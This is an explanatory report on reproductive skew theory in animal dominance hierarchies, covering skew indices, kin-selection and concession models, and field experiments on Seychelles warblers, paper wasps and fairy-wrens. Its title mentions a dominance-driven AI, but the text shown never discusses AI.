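# When Do Animal Hierarchies Turn Despotic? Reproductive Skew Theory and What It Implies for People Facing a Dominance-Driven AI

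## What do biologists mean by a despotic or a tolerant hierarchy?

A dominance hierarchy is a ranking among animals that live together. It forms when they threaten, fight or give way to one another often enough for each pair to settle who yields. The animal that usually gets its way is the dominant of the pair, and the other is the subordinate. Biologists first described such a ranking in domestic hens, which maintain it by pecking, hence the older name "pecking order". Once the ranking is settled, the animals don't have to fight over every meal. The dominant commonly eats first, and in many species it does more of the breeding.

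Social groups differ greatly in how evenly their members share breeding. Emlen (1999), in *Reproductive Skew in cooperatively-breeding-birds*, gives the standard term, reproductive skew, for the way reproduction is divided among same-sex members of a group. In a high-skew society, one or a few dominants do most of the breeding, and in some groups one animal produces nearly all the young while other healthy adults of its sex produce none. In a low-skew society, members share breeding more evenly, sometimes about equally. The term only describes this division, while reproductive skew theory is the set of models that try to explain why skew is high in some places and low in others.

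Much of the evidence comes from cooperative breeders, species in which some group members help raise young that are not their own. In birds, most helpers are grown offspring that have stayed on their parents' territory. The white-browed scrubwren, a small Australian songbird, is a typical case. *Problems of distinguishing among models of reproductive skew within populations* (Magrath 1999) describes a marked population in Canberra where a single breeding female often lived with two or more males. Older males dominated younger ones, the order held from year to year, and subordinates sometimes stayed for many years. DNA fingerprinting suggested that no male ranked below second ever fathered a chick.

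### Measuring skew

A raw count of young can mislead, because luck alone makes families uneven. Four females with identical prospects will rarely end a season with identical numbers of offspring. A useful measure therefore subtracts the unevenness that chance would produce among equals. Ross, Jaeggi and colleagues (2020), in *The multinomial index*, compare several such measures, among them the widely used *B* index of the biologist Peter Nonacs. For *N* females who were all present for the same length of time and had *R* young between them, it is

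*B* = Σ(shareᵢ − 1/*N*)² − (*N* − 1)/(*RN*)

The first term is the sum of the squared differences between each female's share of the young and an equal share. The second term is the amount expected by chance. Ross and colleagues propose a newer index, *M*, which in this simple case equals *N* times *B*. On either index, zero means that the young are distributed about as they would be by chance among equals. A positive value means skew, and a negative value means that breeding is more even than expected by chance.

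Take four females with twelve young between them:

| Young per female | *B* | *M* |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | −0.06 | −0.25 |
| 5, 4, 2, 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 9, 1, 1, 1 | 0.27 | 1.08 |
| 12, 0, 0, 0 | 0.69 | 2.75 |

In the third row, the top female's share is 0.75 and each of the others has about 0.083. The squared distances of these shares from 0.25 add up to 0.333, and subtracting the chance term of 3/48, or 0.0625, gives an index of 0.27. In the second row, the most successful female had five times as many young as the least successful, but the index is almost zero, so a single season like that is not evidence of skew.

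The choice of index matters when groups differ in size. If the group in the third row doubles, so that two females have nine young each and six have one each, the pattern stays the same, but *B* falls by half, to 0.13, while *M* barely moves, at 1.04. An earlier comparison of male primates had found lower skew in groups with more males, but the effect disappeared when Ross and colleagues used *M* to reanalyse the data, which covered 31 species. Older comparisons between species therefore deserve some suspicion.

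Skew can also be much higher over a season than over a lifetime, because a subordinate that has no young this year may inherit the breeding position next year.

Ross, Hooper and colleagues (2023), in *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals*, used a common index, *M*, to place 90 human societies and 49 nonhuman mammal species on one scale. They note that males usually vary more than females in reproductive success, especially where some males have several mates. Cooperative breeders are the exception, with extremely unequal success in both sexes even though mating is generally monogamous.

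### Two senses of "despotic"

Biologists borrowed the word "despotic" from politics and use it in two senses. Sandra Vehrencamp's *A model for the evolution of despotic versus egalitarian societies* (1983) concerns dominants that "bias resources or fitness in their favour". Writers on skew have mostly focused on fitness. Magrath calls a group despotic when one individual monopolises reproduction although others of its sex are present, and egalitarian when members share reproduction equally.

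The other sense is closer to ordinary speech. In *The evolutionary ecology of despotism*, Summers (2005) uses the word for extreme bias in control over limited resources or over other individuals. He reads the anthropological evidence as showing that the two kinds of despotism were closely correlated in traditional human societies, because rulers used their power to have more children and to favour their relatives. The two senses are still distinct, since a tyrant with no children can control others without having any of the reproductive success that indices of skew measure.

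There is also a case for keeping the two apart in animals. In *The ecology of inequality in animal societies*, Strauss and Shizuka sort the advantages an animal can hold into material wealth (food, shelter, territory), relational wealth (allies, rank) and embodied wealth (size, strength, information). These often affect one another. In spotted hyenas, for example, alliances affect rank, and rank affects reproductive success. Still, one kind of wealth may be distributed more unequally than another, and measuring breeding alone would miss the difference.

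The terms are clearest if "skew" refers only to breeding and "despotic" refers to the wider scale. Dominants in a despotic society have a strong advantage in breeding, food or freedom from attack, while in societies that biologists call tolerant or egalitarian the advantage is weak. Most societies fall between the two.

### Relatives, and what evolution can hold in place

In 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the main explanation for how natural selection can favor helpers that never breed. An animal's genes reach the next generation through its own offspring and through the offspring of its relatives, who carry many of the same genes. An animal's inclusive fitness is its own reproduction plus its effect on its relatives' reproduction, with that effect weighted by relatedness. Relatedness, *r*, reflects the probability that two animals share a gene by descent. It is 0.5 between full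 siblings, 0.25 between half-siblings and zero between strangers.

Hamilton's rule uses this weighting to compare two courses of action. In the form that Reeve, Emlen and Keller (1998), in *Reproductive sharing in animal societies*, use, selection favours action *i* over action *j* if

(*P*ᵢ − *P*ⱼ) + *r*(*K*ᵢ − *K*ⱼ) > 0

where *P* is the animal's own number of offspring and *K* is the other party's. Suppose an older sister can raise four young alone and seven with her younger sister's help, while the younger sister could raise one if she left. If she stays and has no young of her own, she gives up one offspring and her sister gains three. The sum is −1 + 0.5 × 3, or 0.5, so selection favours staying. Had the two been strangers, the sum would have been −1, and she should go.

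Relatedness within a family can be asymmetric. A grown offspring living with both its parents is related by 0.5 to its own young and to its parents' next brood, so a new sibling adds as much to its inclusive fitness as a child does. The parents are related to their grandchildren by only 0.25. Emlen points out that in a family of two parents and one grown offspring, the offspring gains no inclusive fitness by breeding itself, so such families should have high skew regardless of other conditions. But not all groups keep this structure. Over six years in the scrubwren population, Magrath found that only 44% of second-ranking males lived with both their mother and their probable father. Another 39% lived with a probable father and an unrelated female, and 17% lived with an unrelated male and female.

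The models also use evolutionary stability to predict which behaviour will last. A behaviour is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly every animal in a population has it, no rare mutant that behaves differently can do better and spread. If dominants let their helpers breed far more than it takes to keep them in the group, a mutant that allows slightly less still keeps its helper and has more young of its own, so its descendants gradually replace the generous type. Where two parties affect each other's success, stability requires each one's behaviour to be the best reply to the other's, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Animals don't need to calculate any of this. When biologists write that a dominant "pays" or "concedes", they are using the language of bargaining to describe the outcome of selection over many generations.

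### Where the theory came from

The central idea dates from 1974, when the biologist Richard Alexander linked dominants' power to monopolise reproduction to subordinates' options for going elsewhere. A dominant that takes too much will soon lose its subordinates if they can leave easily, but it can take nearly everything if they have almost no chance of leaving. Summers traces Vehrencamp's models to this argument. Crespi (2009), in *Social conflict resolution, life history, and the reconstruction of skew*, gives the theory broader origins, arguing that it combined three explanations of social life that had competed in the 1970s: mutual benefit, parental manipulation of offspring, and Hamilton's explanation based on relatedness.

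Vehrencamp presented her model at an ornithological congress in Berlin in 1978, published a version in 1979 and developed it further in 1983. Stephen Emlen independently made similar arguments in 1982. He wrote of dominants "forfeiting" fitness, meaning they give up some breeding to keep a subordinate in the group. The aim from the start was to explain differences between species, in insects as well as birds.

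The 1983 model rests on six assumptions, which Summers sets out:

- There is a single dominant.
- Average fitness per member depends on the size of the group.
- Dominating others costs the dominant nothing.
- The group produces the same number of young whichever animal is dominant.
- A subordinate can escape exploitation only by leaving and breeding alone.
- The cost of leaving depends on the cost of travel and on how many breeding places are free for the number of animals competing for them.

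The third and fifth assumptions matter most. If the dominant loses nothing by dominating and the subordinate's only defence is to leave, the subordinate's prospects elsewhere limit what the dominant can take. Skew should therefore rise as the two animals become more closely related and as independent breeding becomes harder.

Later authors loosened these assumptions. A 1993 paper by Kern Reeve and Francis Ratnieks allowed the subordinate to fight for control of the group, and Nonacs and Hager (2011), in *The past, present and future of reproductive skew theory and experiments*, observe that the latest models follow or modify that paper's format. In 1998 Reeve and colleagues published models in which the dominant has only limited control over who breeds and must spend effort to enlarge its share.

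### Four quantities and three questions

Most of the theory uses four quantities. Three describe the subordinate's position, and the fourth, relatedness, also affects the outcome.

| Symbol | What it measures | Question |
|---|---|---|
| *x*, outside option | What the subordinate could expect to produce if it left and bred alone, where a lone dominant produces 1 | Can it leave? |
| *b*, competitive efficiency | How well the subordinate turns effort into a share of reproduction compared with the dominant, from 0 to 1 | Can it resist? |
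| *k*, group productivity | What the two produce together, on the same scale as *x* | Is it needed? |
| *r*, relatedness | How much the other animal's offspring count for it | Are they kin? |

For the two sisters above, *x* is 1/4, or 0.25, and *k* is 7/4, or 1.75. The younger sister's usefulness is *k* − 1, or 0.75, which means her help adds three-quarters of what her sister could produce alone.

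Outside options can be poor in practice. Only two of the 106 yearling male scrubwrens still resident in Magrath's population became the male of a breeding pair, apparently because females were scarce. Biologists call such obstacles ecological constraints.

A helper's usefulness is hard to measure. If *k* is below 1, the dominant does better alone and has no reason to give up anything to keep a helper. Several field studies of birds have found that helpers have no significant effect on nesting success or breeder survival, which might mean the argument doesn't apply to those species. Emlen replies that most estimates of *k* cover a single year, while the birds live for many. A parent that shelters a grown son through a bad period may gain grandchildren later. This is a reasonable point, but counting later benefits makes *k* harder to estimate and the theory harder to refute.

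A *b* of 0.5 means that the subordinate must put in twice the dominant's effort to win an equal share. Some models instead measure resistance as the subordinate's chance of winning an outright fight for control. The two measures can disagree, since an animal that would lose any fight might still breed in secret.

Nonacs and Hager warn that *x* means the outside option in one set of models and the dominant's effort in a contest in another. In this report, *x* always means the outside option. For contests, *d* is the dominant's effort and *s* is the subordinate's.

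In the classical models, the dominant has full control over breeding and gives the subordinate only as large a share as it takes to make it stay. According to Reeve and colleagues, skew should therefore be highest, and the group most despotic, when the subordinate has poor prospects elsewhere, fights badly, is closely related to the dominant and adds a lot to the group's output. A subordinate that adds a lot will stay for a smaller share, even though it might seem able to hold out for more, because a small share of a large output can be worth as much to it as a large share of a small one. A relative also benefits from the extra young that the dominant raises.

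## What does a dominant pay to keep a subordinate from leaving?

The two sisters in the earlier example would raise seven young together, or four and one apart. If they were strangers, the younger one should leave rather than stay without breeding. But if one of the seven young were her own, she would do as well by staying as by leaving. The older female would then have six, two more than she would have alone. She could give up as many as three without doing worse than she would alone, but if she fully controls who breeds, selection favours giving up only one.

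In the concession model, which takes its name from Clutton-Brock (1998), the dominant gives the subordinate a share of reproduction just large enough to keep it in the group. This share is called the staying incentive. Reeve and Keller (2001), in *Tests of Reproductive-Skew Models in Social Insects*, derive it from Hamilton's rule for a group of two.

### The smallest share that will do

Let *p* be the subordinate's share of the group's young. If the subordinate stays, it has *pk* young and the dominant has (1 − *p*)*k*. If it leaves, it has *x* and the dominant has 1. Once the dominant's young are weighted by relatedness, the subordinate does at least as well by staying when

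*pk* + *r*(1 − *p*)*k* ≥ *x* + *r*

Collecting the terms in *p* on the left gives

*pk*(1 − *r*) ≥ *x* − *r*(*k* − 1)

and the smallest share that meets the condition is

*p* = [*x* − *r*(*k* − 1)] / [*k*(1 − *r*)]

The numerator is the subordinate's net loss from staying without breeding. It gives up *x* offspring of its own, but the dominant raises *k* − 1 more than it would have alone, and each of those counts as *r* to the subordinate. The denominator includes 1 − *r* because each offspring the dominant concedes is one fewer for the dominant, so the subordinate gains one offspring but loses *r* through its relative.

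For unrelated animals, *r* is zero and the formula reduces to *p* = *x*/*k*. For the two females, *p* is 0.25/1.75, or one of the seven young.

The result depends on how strongly the environment discourages leaving:

| Constraints on leaving | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | *x* < *r*(*k* − 1) | The subordinate stays and has no young |
| Moderate | *r*(*k* − 1) < *x* < *k* − 1 | The subordinate stays and receives the staying incentive |
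| Weak | *x* > *k* − 1 | The two breed separately |

Under strong constraints the formula gives a negative number, which means the subordinate would stay even without breeding. The number can't be negative for strangers, because *r*(*k* − 1) is zero. A stranger will stay without breeding only if it has no prospects elsewhere.

When constraints are weak, Reeve and Keller say the dominant refuses the subordinate, whereas in the 1998 paper by Reeve and colleagues the subordinate leaves. The arithmetic is the same in both. If the pair would produce 1.2 young together (*k*) and an unrelated subordinate would produce 0.3 alone (*x*), the subordinate needs 0.3 to stay. That would leave the dominant with 0.9, less than the 1 it could have alone. The models usually assume that a subordinate does no better alone than a dominant would, so *x* is at most 1. Under that assumption, a subordinate that more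 than doubles the dominant's output is always worth keeping.

Some worked values for a group with *k* = 2 follow. They show the smallest share that keeps the subordinate.

| Outside option *x* | Strangers (*r* = 0) | Half-siblings (*r* = 0.25) | Full siblings (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 15% | 3% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 17% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 37% | 30% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

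A stranger's incentive to stay rises in proportion to its outside option, *x*. A full sibling gets no incentive until *x* passes 0.5, after which the incentive rises steeply. In the last row, *x* equals *k* − 1, the point at which the group is barely worth forming, and relatedness makes no difference to the incentive.

Reeve and Keller stress that *x* and *k* should cover all the young the animals can expect to produce until the group breaks up, including any a subordinate may produce if it inherits the nest. A share of 15% therefore need not mean 15% of this year's young. If the prospect of inheriting is worth 0.3 on the same scale, an unrelated subordinate with an outside option of 0.3 will stay without breeding this season.

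### The most a dominant would give up

The dominant's side of the calculation has the same form. With the subordinate in the group, the dominant has (1 − *p*)*k* young of its own and the subordinate has *pk*. Without it, the dominant has 1 and the subordinate has *x*. Keeping the subordinate is worthwhile as long as

(1 − *p*)*k* + *rpk* ≥ 1 + *rx*

which sets an upper limit on the share:

*p*ₘₐₓ = (*k* − 1 − *rx*) / [*k*(1 − *r*)]

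Nonacs and Hager present the two limits together. Any share between them leaves both animals better off than they would be apart. For the two unrelated females, the range is one to three of the seven young. For strangers with *k* = 2 and *x* = 0.3, it is 15% to 50%. If *x* rises to 0.8, the lower limit rises to 40% and the upper limit does not change.

Subtracting one limit from the other gives the width of the window:

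*p*ₘₐₓ − *p* = (1 + *r*)(*k* − 1 − *x*) / [*k*(1 − *r*)]

The window's width is positive exactly when *k* is greater than 1 + *x*, meaning that the two produce more together than their combined total apart. Relatedness changes how wide the window is but not whether it exists, so strangers can form a stable group under the same conditions as sisters if they divide the breeding suitably.

The concession model puts the subordinate's share at the bottom of the window because it gives the dominant full control. If the subordinate controlled its own breeding and had only to avoid eviction, as in the restraint model, its share would be at the top. *Reproductive skew and the evolution of group dissolution tactics* (Buston, Reeve and colleagues, 2007) treats control over the division as more important than rank, and uses the term "allocator" for whichever animal has that control. The allocator's share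 rises with relatedness, group productivity and the difficulty of breeding independently.

Nonacs and Hager are more sceptical. They argue that transactional models establish the range of shares both animals could accept, but that none predicts which share within that range will evolve. This seems right about the algebra. The limits of the range follow from the value of living apart, but predicting a point within it requires a separate assumption about who is in control.

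### Why a more useful subordinate is not paid more

For strangers, multiplying the minimum share *x*/*k* by the group's output *k* gives

*pk* = *x*

The subordinate gets exactly what it could have had by leaving, however much it adds to the group. In the next table, its outside option stays at 0.3 while its contribution to the group varies.

| Group productivity *k* | Subordinate's share | Subordinate's young | Dominant's young | Most the dominant would give up |
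|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20% | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 15% | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 4 | 7.5% | 0.3 | 3.7 | 3 |

As *k* rises from 1.5 to 4, the subordinate's contribution grows from 0.5 to 3 times what a lone dominant produces. The dominant would now give up as many as 3 young to keep its helper, six times as many as before, but it still has to give up only 0.3. The subordinate gets no more young for being more useful, and the entire gain from living together goes to the dominant.

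In the model, even such a valuable helper cannot bargain for more, because the dominant sets the division and the subordinate can only accept it or leave. A subordinate that gets slightly more than 0.3 in the group does better by staying, even if the dominant could easily have given it ten times as much. Leaving would hurt the dominant badly but would not increase the subordinate's own reproduction.

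The outside option has a much more direct effect. If *x* rises from 0.3 to 0.4, an unrelated subordinate gains 0.1 young and the dominant loses 0.1. *Unity and disunity in the search for a unified reproductive skew theory* (Reeve and Shen, 2013) identifies this dependence on the outside option as the centre of Vehrencamp's model and its later extensions. Because of this dependence, a dominant can gain by making its subordinates less able to live alone. Reeve and Keller suggest that an insect queen might do this by restricting a worker's food while it is a larva, although a stunted worker may be a poorer helper.

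Among relatives, a subordinate can have fewer young of its own as its help becomes more valuable. A half-sibling with an outside option of 0.3 needs 0.23 young of its own to stay if *k* is 1.5, 0.07 if *k* is 2, and none if *k* is 4. Its inclusive fitness doesn't fall, because the dominant raises more of its kin.

An important exception arises when the amount of help can vary. The concession model treats *k* as fixed, as if a subordinate that stays automatically does its full share of the work. Inspired by two songbirds, the purple martin and the lazuli bunting, Bowles and Hammerstein instead adapt an economic model of employer and employee. In their model, the subordinate's behaviour affects how much the pair produces, and coercing it may be impossible or not worthwhile. The dominant can then increase its own fitness by conceding more, because the extra help outweighs the smaller share.

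Suppose an unrelated subordinate would stay for 0.3 young and help enough to bring *k* to 2, but with 0.5 young would help more, bringing *k* to 2.5. The dominant keeps 1.7 young in the first case and 2 in the second, so it does better by giving the subordinate more. The subordinate gets the extra young because it can vary its effort. If the dominant could force the same effort without any loss to itself, the subordinate would get only 0.3.

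### Several subordinates

The same logic extends to larger groups. Reeve and Keller describe a model that Reeve and Emlen published in 2000, in which each new member adds less than the one before and every subordinate receives its own staying incentive. Suppose that all the subordinates are strangers with an outside option of 0.3, and that output grows with group size as follows:

| Group size | Total output | Added by the last member | Paid to all subordinates | Dominant's young |
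|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | – | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

The dominant does best with three subordinates. A fourth would add 0.2 to the group's output, but the dominant would have to give up 0.3 to keep it. The group of four produces less per member than a lone dominant would, yet the subordinates still have no better alternative. Reeve and Keller write that dominants in such groups "in effect steal reproduction from subordinates" while leaving them enough to stay.

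A subordinate's prospects outside the group determine how much reproduction the dominant must concede to keep it. The dominant keeps admitting members until another would add less than that. In a group that has grown to this limit, each subordinate therefore receives close to what the last member adds, but not as a reward for usefulness. If life outside gets harder, the dominant concedes less to each subordinate and the group grows.

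### Why relatives get less

A related subordinate gains from the dominant's extra young, so it needs a smaller share of the offspring to stay. Relatedness also pushes that share up, because each offspring the dominant concedes is worth only 1 − *r* to a relative. The first effect is larger whenever *x* is below *k* − 1, which is true in every group worth forming, so closer relatives get less.

The dominant should prefer relatives as helpers. With *k* = 2 and *x* = 0.8, taking in a stranger raises the dominant's inclusive fitness by 0.2 compared with breeding apart, and taking in a full sibling raises it by 0.3. Reeve and Keller report Reeve's result that a subordinate has no such preference if it receives a positive staying incentive. This is because the dominant adjusts the incentive until staying is worth exactly as much to the subordinate as leaving, whether the two are sisters or strangers.

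The formula assumes that two animals are equally related to each other's young, which is not true of a parent and its offspring. A grown offspring living with both its parents gains as much from a new sibling as from a child of its own. Giving it a share of the breeding therefore doesn't affect whether it stays, and a parent in control should concede none. In the groups of three or more that Reeve and colleagues consider, however, the concession model does allow subordinate offspring to breed to some extent.

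In ants, bees and wasps, males develop from unfertilised eggs, so a daughter of a queen that mated once is related by three-quarters to her sisters but by only one-quarter to her brothers. She is related by one-half to her own sons and daughters, so she does better if the queen produces the daughters and she produces the sons. Reeve and Keller therefore think skew could differ between the sexes, with the queen producing every female and the workers some of the males.

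### When several dominants want the same helper

So far the subordinate's only alternative to staying has been to breed alone. In 1998 Reeve published a version called the bidding game, in which the dominants of two or more groups compete for one helper. This changes two of the main predictions. A more useful helper now gets a larger share, and relatedness no longer affects skew.

A simple auction shows why. Two equally strong dominants, both unrelated to the helper, compete for it. Each would have 1 young without the helper and 2 to divide with it (*k* = 2). If one dominant concedes 0.3, the other does better by conceding 0.4 and keeping 1.6 than by losing the helper and having 1. The bidding continues until the helper gets 1 young and the winner keeps 1. If *k* is 4, it continues until the helper gets 3. The helper's share rises from 50% to 75%, and in both cases it gets all the extra young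 that its help produces.

If one of the bidders is the helper's sister, she can't offer the helper less than a non-relative would. In the two-animal model she could, because the extra young she produced with the helper's aid gave the helper a reason to stay. Here the bidding leaves the winner with no more young than it would have had alone, so that reason disappears. The sister also has no kinship reason to outbid her rival, since the helper will have the same number of young in either nest. Reeve and Keller therefore expect many groups of non-relatives where bidding is common, along with low skew and frequent moves between nests.

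A helper's usefulness therefore raises what a dominant must offer to keep it when more than one dominant can use its help, they compete for it, and helpers are scarce. If two dominants each have room for one helper and three equal helpers are available, neither dominant needs to offer more than the other.

Some animals have more than one group to choose from. Grinsted and Field (2017), in *Biological markets in cooperative breeders*, ran large field experiments on the paper wasp *Polistes dominula*. They found that subordinates could have joined other nests that offered them as much as the ones they chose, and far more than breeding alone. When the researchers removed females that had joined a nest, the dominants couldn't easily replace them. For these wasps, an estimate of *x* based on solitary breeding would be much too low.

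In *Market forces influence helping behaviour in cooperatively breeding paper wasps* (2017), the same two researchers gave subordinates more alternatives by freeing nesting spots and providing additional partners across whole subpopulations. Subordinates responded by foraging less. They gained a lighter workload, a concession the basic model leaves out, rather than a larger share of the breeding. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of bidding, because free nesting spots also make it easier to breed alone.

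### What the dominant must control and know

Clutton-Brock names three conditions for concession theory to apply. Subordinates must increase the dominant's fitness, a share of the breeding must make them less likely to leave or challenge the dominant, and the dominant must be able to control their breeding without reducing its own fitness. The third is the hardest to meet. A dominant that had to guard its nest all day against a subordinate's eggs might do better to let the subordinate breed more than the staying incentive requires. A subordinate that can win a fight for control of the group may also need a peace incentive, which the formula above omits.

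The model also assumes that a dominant can give a subordinate just enough to keep it from leaving. To do this, the dominant's behaviour must track the subordinate's outside option, usefulness and relatedness. That requires reliable cues, but a subordinate that has explored nearby territories probably knows more about its own prospects than the dominant does.

A dominant's uncertainty about a subordinate's outside option can help or hurt the subordinate. Suppose an unrelated dominant with *k* = 2 can't tell apart two equally common types of subordinate, with outside options of 0.3 and 0.5. If it concedes 15% of the group's young, only the weaker type stays, and the dominant averages 1.35 young. If it concedes 25%, both types stay and it has 1.5. It should therefore concede 25%, which gives the weaker type 0.5 young when 0.3 would have been enough to keep it. But if the stronger type's outside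 option is 0.8, keeping both types would require conceding 40% and leave the dominant with 1.2. It does better to concede 15% and let the stronger type leave, even though the two would have produced more young together than apart.

*Cooperative breeding and the selection for information sharing among groupmates* (Olivier, Fawcett and colleagues, 2025) finds both effects in a fuller version of the concession model. Dominants usually benefit from learning more about their subordinates, while subordinates should generally limit what dominants can learn. The average concession is highest when dominants have imperfect information. Dominants concede less to close kin, so related subordinates would benefit especially from concealing their kinship. The researchers suggest that this may help explain why true kin recognition is rare in nature.

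Their model also links a subordinate's usefulness to its outside option, which the basic version treats as separate. A strong, healthy animal may be both a better helper and a better breeder on its own. In other species, different animals may be suited to each role. Some naked mole-rats, for example, have a body type suited to helping, while others have one suited to leaving. Where the best helpers are also the best able to breed alone, they may well have more young than other subordinates. An observer could easily take this as a reward for their help, when they had more young because they were able to leave.

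## Why do subordinates stay instead of leaving?

The concession model takes the outside option, *x*, as given. In nature, *x* depends on an animal's chance of finding somewhere to breed and on how many young it would raise there. If a subordinate that leaves has a one-in-five chance of getting a territory, and would raise three-quarters as many young there as a lone dominant would, *x* is 0.2 × 0.75, or 0.15.

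Writers on the subject often conflate two claims about *x*, a subordinate's prospects outside the group. The first is that grown animals stay because those prospects are poor. The second is that poor prospects determine how unequally the group divides its breeding. The first could be true and the second false, since animals with nowhere to go might breed freely where they are or not breed at all. An experiment that opens up new territories and counts the helpers that leave tests only the first claim. To test the second, someone has to measure how much subordinates breed within the group.

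### What makes leaving a poor choice

One common reason subordinates stay is a lack of free territories, which biologists call habitat saturation. By 1959, the Seychelles warbler, a small songbird, had fallen to 26 birds, all on the 29-hectare island of Cousin. Conservationists bought the island in 1968 and let its native forest grow back (Komdeur 1997, *Inter-island transfers and population dynamics of Seychelles Warblers Acrocephalus sechellensis*). By 1982 there were nearly 320 birds on 115 territories, and numbers then levelled off. With one breeding pair to a territory, roughly 90 birds had no territory to breed in.

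Seychelles warblers had suitable land nearby, and the island of Cousine is only 1.6 kilometres away. But Komdeur, Burke and Dugdale (2016), in *Seychelles warblers*, report that only six birds crossed between islands in 28 years, although the species is as well built for flight as its relatives that migrate long distances. Komdeur (2003), in *Adaptations and maladaptations to island living in the Seychelles Warbler*, notes that the birds could have bred more successfully on a new island. Even a good breeding site adds almost nothing to *x* if animals almost never reach it.

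A free territory is also of little use without a mate, as the bachelor scrubwrens in Canberra showed. Harsh and unpredictable seasons can also keep subordinates at home, even where land and mates are plentiful. *Test of the Ecological Basis of Cooperative Breeding in Red-Cockaded Woodpeckers* (Walters, Copeyon and Carter, 1992) summarises Emlen's argument that inexperienced birds breed so badly in poor years that they do better to stay with their families. The paper suggests that this may apply to species in the dry parts of Africa and Australia.

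Comparisons between species give this some support. In 2011 Walter Jetz and Dustin Rubenstein found that cooperative breeding in birds is more common where rainfall varies greatly from year to year. But the direction of cause is uncertain. Charlie Cornwallis and colleagues argued in 2017 that birds that already breed cooperatively are better at colonising harsh places. These comparisons concern where helpers occur, so they can help explain why subordinates stay but not how groups share breeding.

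### Waiting to inherit

A subordinate that stays may eventually inherit the territory. Ragsdale (1999), in *Reproductive skew theory extended*, added this possibility to the skew models and found that stable groups could form under a wider range of conditions. Under some conditions, a dominant could monopolise breeding when the subordinate was unrelated, or when living together did not increase output.

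A simple calculation shows how. Suppose that every animal has an 80% chance of surviving from one season to the next, so an animal alive now can expect five seasons, including this one. An unrelated subordinate that leaves produces *x* in each of them, or 5*x* in total. If it stays without breeding, it produces nothing until the dominant dies. Each year there is a 16% chance that the dominant dies and the subordinate survives, and a 64% chance that both survive and the wait continues. Its chance of ever inheriting is therefore

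0.16 / (1 − 0.64) = 0.44

Once it inherits, it can expect five seasons with an output of 1 in each. Waiting is worth 0.44 × 5, or 2.2, which is more than 5*x* whenever *x* is below 0.44. The threshold depends on the length of the queue and on how safe it is to wait:

| Subordinate's situation | Waiting is better if *x* is below |
|---|---|
| Next in line | 0.44 |
| Second in line | 0.30 |
| Next in line, with 90% yearly survival while it waits | 0.64 |

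The calculation assumes that no animal jumps the queue, and that a subordinate gives up its place by leaving.

Inheritance matters much more in some species than in others. Of 219 subordinate warblers that researchers monitored, only eight inherited the territory where they hatched. Most of the others that waited were waiting for a vacancy elsewhere. Waiting to inherit is more valuable in the paper wasp *Polistes dominula*. Subordinates sometimes inherit the nest and occasionally lay eggs before that, and Grinsted and Field cite earlier work showing that they produce more offspring of their own than females that nest alone.

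### Warblers on empty islands

The warblers provided an unusually direct test of the claim about staying. In September 1988, conservationists caught 29 adults on Cousin and took them by motorboat to Aride, an island without warblers. They moved another 29 to Cousine in mid-1990. Komdeur compared the young that hatched on the new islands with those on Cousin:

| | Cousin (full) | Aride (new) | Cousine (new) |
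|---|---|---|---|
| Average age at leaving home | 23.3 months | 4.0 months | 4.2 months |
| Average age at first breeding | 47.3 months | 8.1 months | 8.3 months |
| Territories with helpers | 25.5% | 0 | 0 |

In the first two years on Aride and the first year on Cousine, all 105 young that left home found territories about as good as those where they had hatched.

The new islands also had much more food, which complicates the comparison. Over the first three years, territories on Aride averaged about 16 times the quality of those on Cousin, measured by the insects available. But rich territory alone can't explain why young birds left early, because on Cousin the young from the best territories stayed longest, for 43 months on average. Young on Aride came from even richer territories and left at four months, when equally rich land was free.

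The transfers also created vacancies on Cousin. *Conserving the Seychelles Warbler Acrocephalus sechellensis by translocation* (Komdeur, Bullock and Rands, 1991) reports that birds without territories of their own filled them within six hours. The newcomers had all been subordinates on territories no better than the ones they took over. Subordinates on good territories seem to have done better by waiting than by taking a poor territory of their own.

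The same preference appeared on the new islands as they filled up. In October 1990, three one-year-olds on Aride had stayed to help on good territories, although plenty of poorer land was free and there was no shortage of mates. The first helper on Cousine appeared in September 1991, also while poorer land was free. The value of staying and the value of leaving both depended on what other birds had already done. As helpers accumulated on the good territories, each gained less by staying, and some then left even for poor land (Komdeur 1995, *Transfer experiments of Seychelles warblers to new islands*).

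Komdeur originally explained these choices by kinship. A pair without helpers raised 0.85 fledglings a year on a good territory and 0.19 on a poor one, while a helper on a good territory added 0.77. If those extra young were the helper's full siblings, helping would be worth about four times as much as breeding on a poor territory.

Genetic tests later weakened this explanation. Males from other territories father about 40% of the young, and subordinate females often lay eggs of their own, so a subordinate's average relatedness to the nestlings on its home territory is only 0.13. Multiplied by that relatedness, the extra 0.77 fledglings come to 0.10, about the same as a bird's own 0.19 fledglings on a poor territory multiplied by a relatedness of 0.5. A later estimate found that a helper increases the number of fledglings per breeding attempt by only 18%, which makes the benefit through relatives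 even smaller. Komdeur and colleagues now think that subordinates' own breeding matters more. They also found that birds that waited on a good territory and later bred there were more successful over their lifetimes than birds that left at one year old to breed on a worse one.

The transfers are strong evidence that the outside option affects whether subordinates stay. They provide little evidence about how groups share reproduction, because the young birds on the new islands at first lived in pairs, without subordinates, so there was no skew to measure.

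### Mates for fairy-wrens and holes for woodpeckers

Stephen Pruett-Jones and M. J. Lewis tested the effect of scarce mates on the superb fairy-wren, an Australian songbird in which young males often stay as helpers. In an experiment published in 1990, they removed breeding males from their territories. Nearly all the available helpers soon moved into the vacancies, but not into territories where the female was also missing. These birds were short of females as well as land. More recently, Backhouse, Osmond and colleagues, in *Population decline reduces cooperative breeding in a spatially heterogenous population*, linked a fall in superb fairy-wren numbers to a fall in cooperative breeding.

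Splendid fairywrens, a closely related species, responded less strongly. Johnson and Pruett-Jones (2025), in *Ecological constraints alone cannot explain delayed dispersal in splendid fairywrens*, created breeding vacancies for young males, but males filled only half of them, taking about three days on average. If a lack of openings were the only thing keeping helpers at home, more of them should have moved.

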